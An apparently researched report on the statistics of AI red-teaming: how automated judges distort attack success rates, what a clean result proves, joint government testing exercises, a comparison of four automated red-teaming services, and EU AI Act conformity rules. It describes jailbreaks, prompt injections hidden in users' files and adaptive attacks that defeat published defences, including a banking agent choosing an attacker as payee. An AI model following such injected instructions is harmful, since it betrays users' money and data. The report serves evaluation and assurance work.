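Even with the same goals and the same number of tries, the judge can make equally vulnerable systems look different. Let *a* be the true share of attempts that succeed under the success criteria. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also marks as successes. With one try per goal, the rate that testers should expect to report is:

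expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems, each with *a* = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If testers make 200 attempts on each system, 100 really succeed and 100 really fail.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes marked as successes | 76 | 90 |
| Real failures marked as successes | 16 | 30 |
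| Reported success rate | 92 of 200, or 46% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 160 of 200, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |

Attackers succeed equally often against both systems, but System B looks considerably less safe. A report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

Real judges make such uneven errors. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two Meta models. A human had also labelled the responses. For Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, compared with 5.0% under the human's labels. The hospital's two sellers, with rates of 2% and 8%, could therefore be selling the same model.

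Two of the eight judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes that the human had found for Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 for Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews, so it made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look less safe because it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models. However, one person did all the labelling, and the gap that the HarmBench classifier found was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a larger reversal from other researchers' work. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

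Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases counts any other response as a success, even nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under such a judge and 2.7% under one that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. For one model, they reviewed the 50 responses that an automated scorer had picked as most promising, and 31 merely translated the request back into English. Researchers often use whatever definition is built into a borrowed tool. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

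False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If attackers beat a system 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the formula gives an expected reported success rate of 5.85%, and about 85% of the reported successes would be false. Repeated tries make this worse because each one is another chance for the judge to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count about 39% of goals as achieved after 50 tries, even if the system never complied. After 392 tries, the same arithmetic gives 98%.

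*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels of responses to several kinds of attack on four open models and found that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False positives made up an especially large share of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that can involve up to 10,000 tries per request. These results understate the judges' everyday accuracy, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. However, the flagged responses are the ones that make up a reported success rate.

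Testers can correct for these errors if they know the two rates. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B, and both equal the true 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the rates from a sample labelled by both people and the judge, and how to widen the confidence interval to allow for the size of that sample. Testers need such a sample for each system, though. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, which would reintroduce the problem the correction is meant to solve.

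Some comparisons are still useful. All eight judges in the study by Wan and colleagues ranked one attack far above another, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points. An imperfect judge can distinguish a system that nearly always fails from one that seldom does, but it is much less reliable for the small differences between good products, which a buyer or certifier is most likely to care about.

### What a clean result proves

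An attack success rate of 0% is also an estimate. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate, which Kaur uses for clean results, is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 5% for 60 attempts, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000, although all three reports would have the same headline figure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for drug trials in which nobody had a side effect, and says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

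That advice applies to judges. If a judge catches only half of real successes, the upper bound on the true success rate doubles, so 300 attempts without a flagged success would mean a true rate of at most about 2%.

Bounding one system's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two systems. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per system. A clean result is also weaker evidence when failures are rare. If a system's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts with no harmful response raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, but only by a factor of 1.3 if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

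The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are, because testers often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how similarly the system responds to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similar prompts certainly make a clean result weaker evidence than it appears.

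The attempts must also represent those the system will meet in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts are supposed to resemble attacks rather than ordinary use, so this difference doesn't prove that they are bad. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so we can still only assume that they resemble real attacks.

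Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem for the rule. The formula treats each attempt as a draw from a fixed population, but an adaptive attacker's chance of success changes during the attack. This is why Kaur counts a whole expert campaign as a single trial.

The more serious difficulty arises after the test, because real attackers don't have to choose attacks at random. Suppose that one in a thousand possible attacks works on a system. There is about a 74% chance that none of 300 randomly drawn attacks would work, and the tester could then correctly report that the success rate is probably below 1%. But an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it and share it with others, and it may succeed nearly every time. The tester's bound is correct for random draws from the attacks sampled, but it doesn't apply when an attacker repeats one known to work.

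NIST's agent tests show how large this effect can be. The strongest existing attack on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for 12 published defences. Most had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

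A certifier could respond by hiring adaptive attackers, and for security it probably should. The test would be more realistic, but the certifier could no longer use the simple statistics. To judge how much it means when the attackers fail, it would need the two rates Kaur asks for: how often the same team breaks dangerous systems and how often it breaks acceptable ones.

### Red teaming that only looks for examples

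Chouldechova and colleagues exempt open-ended searches for failures from their criticism because these searches aren't meant to measure how often failures occur. They describe such work as a type of "existence proof". One reproducible failure proves that the failure is possible, without a representative sample, a fixed number of tries or a judge with known error rates. For example, Microsoft didn't need a success rate to know that it should repair the flaw its red team found in a video product.

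An assessor could still use red teaming, which the paper does not condemn in general. If a requirement forbids a certain failure outright, one confirmed example is enough to reject the product or demand a repair, although somebody must check that the example violates the requirement, as the ten political requests show. But finding no failures is not enough to justify approval. And if searches find three problems in one product and seven in another, those counts cannot show which is safer, because the teams may have differed in skill, time or luck.

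### What a comparable report must state

Current reports rarely give enough detail to meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the attack success rate are often ambiguous, and that testers usually cannot repair a comparison afterwards unless they logged the individual attempts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful response. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

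Official guidance does not yet fill the gap. In 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge", and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, left red-team testing out of its best-practice document. The recommendations of Chouldechova, Kaur, Wan, Nguyen and their colleagues overlap a good deal, and together they would require a report to state:

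- what counts as success, including the policy or requirement and its date, and whether a response must be harmful or merely not a refusal;
- which goals the testers used, who chose them and how, and whether complying with each one would really violate the requirement;
- which version of the system they attacked, with its instructions, filters and randomness settings;
- what the attackers knew, what they could change, how much time and computing power they had, and whether they could adapt their attacks to the system;
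- the number of successes and the number of trials as whole numbers, and whether a trial is a response, a goal or a whole campaign;
- how many tries each goal received, when the testers stopped, and how the success rate changed as the tries increased;
- how often the unmodified requests succeeded with the same number of tries;
- which judge decided, with its version, instructions and pass threshold, and its true and false positive rates against human labels for each system and each type of attack;
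- a confidence interval that allows for related prompts or, if no attack succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate;
- for adaptive campaigns, how often the same procedure succeeds against a system already known to be unsafe and against one known to be acceptable;
- where an assessor can obtain the log of individual attempts, so that it can recalculate the rate by its own rules.

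## Several testers, one system: joint government tests and four automated services

A report that met every item on this list would show an assessor how one tester arrived at a number, but not whether a second tester would get the same number for the same system. The most direct evidence on that comes from three joint exercises by government institutes and from a comparison of four automated red-teaming services.

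### How laboratories check one another

Laboratories that measure physical things have dealt with this problem for a long time. Suppose several of them measure lead in drinking water. Each can check its method on a reference sample, whose lead content somebody has already established with great care. An organiser can also run a proficiency test by dividing one batch of water into portions and sending them to all the laboratories without telling them the answer. The laboratories use their everyday methods, and the organiser scores each result:

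z = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A score above 3 or below −3 usually counts as a failure, and the laboratory then has to find out what went wrong.

Laboratories also state the uncertainty of a result. It should cover everything that could have shifted the number, including the method and the operator, not just chance variation in the sample. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to evaluate this uncertainty and, where suitable schemes exist, to compare their results with those of other laboratories.

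By this standard, a true comparison of AI testers would use the results each one got from testing the same system separately.

### Three institutes and one model

The network of government AI bodies now called NAAIMES ran its joint exercises when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025: leaks and fraud | July 2025: cybersecurity |
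|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
| Material | Three benchmarks of ability | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking tasks |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia in one language each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

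The 2024 pilot comes closest to a laboratory comparison, although it involved no red teaming. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three institutes tested the same open model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's. The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how a program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

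Proficiency tests exist to catch this kind of fault. Had Singapore worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9%.

The institutes differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, because they deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK's score was 73.3, Singapore's was 77.5 and the US institute's was 82.7. The US team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its instructions. It reported a margin of 0.3 points, and the UK reported 0.4. The 9.4-point gap between their scores was almost 19 times the combined margin of 0.5 points. The margins match the random error expected from the number of questions in the benchmark, so they leave out the effect of prompt choice, which was far larger. A customer who saw only the UK's result would not have known that another competent institute could score the same model nearly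 ten points higher.

The pilot was limited as a comparison of laboratories. The teams met every week, so they did not work separately, and they reached their final agreement on GSM8K after correcting the code together. Both tests also have answer keys. Red-teamers have to find failures before anyone can score them, so their results probably vary more than the pilot's.

### The same requests in ten languages

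The February 2025 exercise was closer to red teaming. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Institutes elsewhere mostly translated prompts and judged the answers.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Chinese tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Their results could have shown how much the change of laboratory mattered, but the chapters on the two languages compare them with English and don't compare either country's figures with Singapore's.

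Changing the language of the tests affected the results considerably. In Japan's tests, prompt-injection attacks on one model succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. For the other model, the rates were 23% and 33%. A Japanese company that tested only in English would have seen little difference between the two models, although attacks in Japanese, the language its staff would use, succeeded almost twice as often on one as on the other. Across all languages and types of harm, the effect was smaller, with both models staying within about 10 to 15 points of their English results.

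Some of these differences may come from the translation. One English prompt asked the model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral verb meaning "to copy". Another prompt asked for help in misusing a poem by T. S. Eliot, but the Cantonese reviewers were judging the answers in Canada, where his work is out of copyright, so the request broke no rule there. Two laboratories can therefore give different tests even when they use the same list of prompts.

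Scores also depended on whether people or an automated judge graded the answers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. On 400 Japanese prompts, it flagged 41 of the 81 answers from one model that people found unacceptable, and 11 of 30 from the other. It raised no false alarms, and both methods ranked the models in the same order, but a company that relied on the judge would have reported less than half the second model's true failure rate. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while grading, which may have hidden further disagreement.

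The human reviewers were not always consistent either. French and English reviewers sometimes reached different verdicts on equivalent answers, and Korean reviewers occasionally changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth that came from the reviewers.

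### Agents and the choice of benchmark

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, in which the institutes tested agents. Singapore again led and ran the strand on leaks and fraud. The average pass rate across languages was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

These pass rates are hard to interpret because they combine three kinds of task: a user asks for something harmful, an innocent user's files contain hidden instructions, or an innocent request is vague enough to go wrong. Refusing counts as a pass when the request is harmful but as a failure when it is innocent and vague. An agent could also fail an innocent task because it could not use its tools, which happened in about 30% of the English cases.

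France's results show how much the mix of tasks affects the score. In French, the stronger model passed 92% of the private-information tasks that contained hidden instructions, but only 31% of those in which the user asked for something harmful. In English the figures were 84% and 34%. Whether the model looks safer in French or English therefore depends on the mix of the two kinds of task. The French team concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret.

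In Canada's tests, the weaker model's pass rate on tasks about private information was about 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the model was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, just as it was worse at using its tools, rather than more careful. The team expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An assessor who saw only the pass rate would treat this weakness as a safeguard, though the next upgrade might remove it.

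Automated judges did worse with agents than with chat. The better of the two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

For the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia measured how often two models could solve hacking exercises. Here a high score means a more capable model and possibly a more dangerous one. All three institutes began from common settings, with ten attempts per task, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect:

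| Benchmark | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode (79 tasks) | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Model E solves two thirds of the hacking tasks in one benchmark and a tenth of those in the other, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. The models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, but any fixed limit between those two figures would pass Model E on one and fail it on the other.

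Most of the other settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Small changes to the instructions had no significant effect overall, and neither did removing a single tool. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, a randomness setting, clearly affected Model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, although the report's closing summary attributes this decline to Model F. In the other strand, South Korea varied the temperature for a different model and saw no significant change. Testers therefore can't assume that a setting with little effect on one model will have little effect on another.

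Faults in the tests also affected the results. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues note that the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but that the success rates may be too low, which would make a model look safer than it is in a test for dangerous abilities.

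Chance also affected the results. In ten attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks, Model E both succeeded and failed on 39 tasks, and Model F did so on 45. Two laboratories that each attempted these tasks once could easily have recorded opposite results on about half the benchmark, even with identical equipment.

The cybersecurity strand did not measure differences between laboratories, though it could have, since three of them started from the same settings. They divided the later variations among themselves, and the analysis groups the results by model, benchmark and setting instead of by laboratory. This suited the exercise's aim, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* as improving test methods, not ranking models.

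### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to code the role of each of the network's ten institutes in each exercise. The coding was done to check whether nine or ten governments had independently reached the same result, as the long list of countries on the reports could suggest.

Singapore and the UK led part of all three exercises and ran models in each. The United States and Japan each led and ran tests in one. Australia never led but ran tests in two, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran tests in one. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model. Canada translated prompts, judged answers and wrote analyses. Kenya did similar work and also wrote ten new fraud tasks for the 2025 agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring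 method.

Adan and colleagues stress that a missing record does not prove that an institute had no role, and it is unclear from the reports whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. They are mainly concerned with power, because an institute that can't run or repeat a test has little control over what it examines. They also point out that the automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little say over the scoring tools, though they don't claim that one caused the other.

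The February 2025 exercise had nine participating institutes but, for most languages, only one set of model outputs. Reviewers in another country can correct a judge's verdicts, but an assessor cannot learn from their reviews what a different laboratory would have found.

### Four services and the same 46 scenarios

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated red-teaming services: PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam. The researchers set up ten existing open-source applications built around AI agents, including a trading assistant, an online shop and a smart home, and wrote 46 scenarios. Each scenario specifies a rule the agent must keep, what the attacker may touch and what counts as a violation. The researchers ran each service three times on every scenario, restoring the application to its starting state before each attempt.

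A separate program checked what had happened, for example whether a customer's details appeared in an outgoing email, so the comparison did not rely on the services' own verdicts. This removes the differences between judges that make many other comparisons unreliable.

| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Scenarios broken at least once | Broken by this service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 1 |
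| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 2 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 1 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 0 |
| All four | 134 of 552 (24.3%) | 18 | |

Three services had the same success rate but did not break all the same scenarios. All four services broke the same 12. PyRIT and Dreadnode both broke one more, PyRIT and Promptfoo both broke another, and only one service broke each of the remaining four.

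A buyer who used only DeepTeam would have missed six of the 18 weaknesses the group found, and one who used only PyRIT would have missed three. Adding Dreadnode to PyRIT raises the total from 15 to 17, but adding DeepTeam to any of the others doesn't raise the total at all. The value of a second tester therefore depends on what it finds that the first one misses, which can't be judged from its overall success rate.

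Part of the difference between the services may be luck. Four weaknesses were found by only one service, each in just one of its three runs. A service with a one-in-three chance of breaking a scenario would fail in all three runs about 30% of the time, so the others might have found these weaknesses with a few more tries. Repetition helped PyRIT, which broke about 12 scenarios in an average pass through the list and 15 over three passes. A buyer with a small budget should probably run the same service several times before paying for another.

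Some services were also more consistent than others. Zhou and colleagues gave partial credit for partial leaks and totaled the scores for each pass. PyRIT's totals stayed between 10.25 and 10.75 out of 46, while Dreadnode's ranged from 8.5 to 12.5. Their averages were almost identical, but a customer who bought a single pass from Dreadnode could have received either a poor report or the best one in the study.

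None of the four services broke the other 28 scenarios, but their failures should not count as four independent assurances, because the services may miss the same weaknesses. All the attackers ran on GPT models, which the researchers chose because some newer models may refuse to write attacks. The number of attempts was also small. Attackers that could message the agent directly got ten messages, and those that had to plant instructions in outside material got one attempt. The average run took about one to two minutes, and PyRIT's would have cost less than two cents at list prices. By comparison, contestants in Gray Swan's injection competition made hundreds of attempts per scenario on each model.

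A scenario in which no attack succeeded can still provide little assurance. In one such scenario, set in a banking application, the attacker had to divert a bill payment. In one run, the agent selected the attacker as the payee and then asked the user to confirm, as its instructions required. The test ended at that point, and the checking program correctly recorded no violation because no money had moved. Whether the bank's customer would have lost money depends on how carefully people read confirmation requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as a failure to demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions, not as evidence that the agent is secure.

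GreyZone is closer to a proficiency test than anything in the joint government exercises, because every attacker faced the same targets and the researchers published the results side by side. However, the researchers ran all four services themselves, using their own connecting software, and a supplier's staff might have got better results from its product. The study also included no human red teams. Their results may overlap less than those of the services, because human teams do not all depend on the same family of models.

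### What red teaming still lacks

Red teaming has early versions of reference samples. GreyZone provides resettable targets with an independent check on success, but nobody knows how many of its 46 scenarios a sufficiently good attacker could break; 18 is the minimum. A red-team firm that breaks 15 cannot tell whether it has missed three weaknesses or thirty, because it has no accepted value to compare its result with, as a water laboratory does. An organiser could avoid this problem by planting known flaws in a system.

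Zhou and colleagues have released their samples, which lets anyone check the work but also lets suppliers tune their products to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be as open as possible while withholding details such as successful jailbreaks, partly to keep test material out of training data. To keep the samples useful, an organiser of proficiency tests would probably have to go further and replace the hidden flaws after each round. It would also need to give every tester the same version of the model, which is easier with open models.

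There seem to be no regular proficiency tests. The 2024 pilot came close to one for benchmarks, but there appears to be no published equivalent in which several red-team firms attack the same product without seeing one another's work. Such a scheme would be especially useful if the organiser included both a system with known serious flaws and one it considered acceptable, because it would then produce the two rates that Kaur asks for.

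Many reports give a confidence interval, but it usually covers only the random choice of prompts or attempts. The three institutes' SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins that the US and UK stated. Three results are too few for a good estimate, and the institutes varied their prompts on purpose, but the difference is too large to ignore. An assessor could ask for a similar measure of the spread between red teams only after several teams had tested the same system.

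Official guidance is moving in this direction, mostly for benchmarks. According to UK AISI, the network's July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators covers how to make model settings and scoring rules comparable and how to keep proper logs. The network plans to cover agents next. Buyers usually need a test of the complete system instead of the model inside it, and the Singaporean institute has separately discussed how to do this.

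ISO/IEC is preparing two relevant documents in its AI testing series. ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red teaming, was still at an early stage in March 2026. ISO/IEC 42119-8, on generative AI, was also unpublished in early 2026. Its working title limits it to assessing the quality of systems that answer a text prompt with text. With that scope, it would not cover most of the agent tests described here, in which the failure is an action such as making a payment or deleting a file.

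A red-teaming standard could set common terms and rules for planning, record-keeping and report contents. It would also help accreditation bodies, which need a documented method to assess firms against. But it could not set the number of successful attacks that is too many for a particular product, and it would not make two teams equally good at finding them. The institutes in the 2024 pilot had agreed on the model, the benchmark and the number of worked examples, yet their first results were still 6.5 points apart. They closed most of that gap by comparing results and looking for the mistake. A standard could require such comparisons, but testers would still have to find the mistakes themselves.

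## What the EU AI Act accepts as evidence for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use, but in most cases the provider may carry out the assessment itself. The Act requires a third party only for certain biometric systems, such as face identification, and for products whose own safety laws already call for an outside body, so the question of substituting a red-team report for third-party assessment arises only in those cases.

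### Who has to assess the system

Article 43 of the Act sets out the conformity assessment procedures. The European Commission's online edition of the Act (*Article 43*) gives the rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the current rules come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
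|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has applied harmonised standards | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
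| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law |

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the Act's three steps for internal control. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Third, it verifies that the design process and the monitoring of the AI system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool with this mark relies on the provider's own assessment.

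The law requires no third-party assessment for these uses, so there is none for a red-team report to replace. The report would add outside evidence that the law does not require. The Commission may later extend notified-body assessment to these uses, but it has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The stricter biometric rules cover remote identification, the categorisation of people by biometric data, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

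A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The provider must go to a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if common specifications exist but it has not applied them. If the Commission has recognised a standard with a restriction, a notified body must also assess the restricted part. The provider may choose the notified body, unless the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the system, in which case a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

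An AI system in a product such as a lift or a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering that product requires third-party assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The 2026 amendment states explicitly that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. A system that is both part of such a product and on the Annex III list is assessed under the product rules.

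### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes an assessment in which a notified body makes two decisions. It first decides whether the provider's quality management system meets Article 17, which covers areas including design control, testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation and decides whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

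The provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Article 45 of the amended Act also requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the full text. A provider therefore can't easily shop around for a lenient assessor.

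Annex VII lets the body go beyond the documents in several ways:

- Where relevant, the body has full access to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for its task.
- It may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
- It can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

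Annex VII has no separate category for tests an independent firm ran before the application. A red-team report reaches the notified body as part of the provider's file, so the body will probably treat it like the provider's other tests, however independent the testers were. But Annex VII does not oblige the body to repeat a test it finds adequate, and Article 34 requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens on providers while keeping the necessary rigour. The Act therefore leaves room for substitution in the modest sense, where a red-team report replaces evidence the body would otherwise have to gather.

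If the red-team report covers an old version of the system, the notified body could require the provider to have the current one tested. If the body does not trust the method or the testers, it should run its own tests. The Act does not specify how to tell these cases apart, and two notified bodies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same report. The details that make attack success rates comparable, such as the log of individual attempts and the judge's error rates, would help a body decide.

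A good red-team report may be more useful when the notified body has limited access to the model. A body that cannot examine the parameters has to rely on how the system behaves, and careful attacks through the normal interface are one of the better ways to test that. The report could also help the provider keep its parameters private, because the body has to exhaust other reasonable means of checking the system before it can demand them.

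If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. Otherwise, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and further red teaming would not remove that requirement.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may retest the certified system during those audits. The provider must also notify the body of any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for regulated products,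 and can be renewed after reassessment. A red-team report on one version can remain informative for that long only if the system and attackers' methods barely change.

Article 46 allows a national regulator to authorise a system temporarily in an emergency, before the assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to temporarily accepting other evidence in place of a completed assessment. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, which a red-team report could help it do faster, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. For regulated products, only the exceptions in the product law apply.

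### Who may do the assessing

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out the rules on independence and competence for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They may, however, use assessed systems for personal purposes or where the body needs them for its operations. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

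These rules would exclude many red-team firms as they usually work. A firm that finds a weakness often advises the customer on how to repair it and then tests the repair, which looks like consultancy. The firm would have to stop doing this work or separate it convincingly from its assessments.

Article 31 also requires notified bodies to have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. Skilled attackers would meet only part of this requirement. They may know how to make a face-recognition system fail but not how to judge whether its training data represents the people it will be used on.

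Each member state has a notifying authority that checks applicants and notifies the Commission and the other member states of those that succeed. An applicant can prove its competence with an accreditation certificate or other documents. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant submits a certificate and two months if it doesn't.

The 2026 amendment added codes that limit what each body may assess. AIB 0201 covers remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204 covers machine-learning systems that process images and video. Competence in medical software would therefore not entitle a body to certify a face-identification system. Generative AI has its own code, as does a group of emerging technologies that includes AI agents.

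A red-team firm that cannot become a notified body may still work for one. Article 33 allows subcontracting on several conditions:

- the subcontractor must itself meet the requirements of Article 31;
- the provider must agree to the arrangement;
- the notified body must inform its notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work;
- the body must keep the documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available for five years after the contract ends.

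The notified body also needs enough expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work, so it can't base a certificate on the conclusions of attackers whose methods it doesn't understand. It is somewhat unclear how much of the testing it can delegate. Annex VII requires the body to carry out the necessary tests "itself directly", but Article 33 suggests that it can subcontract specific tasks. A cautious body would at least supervise those tasks closely.

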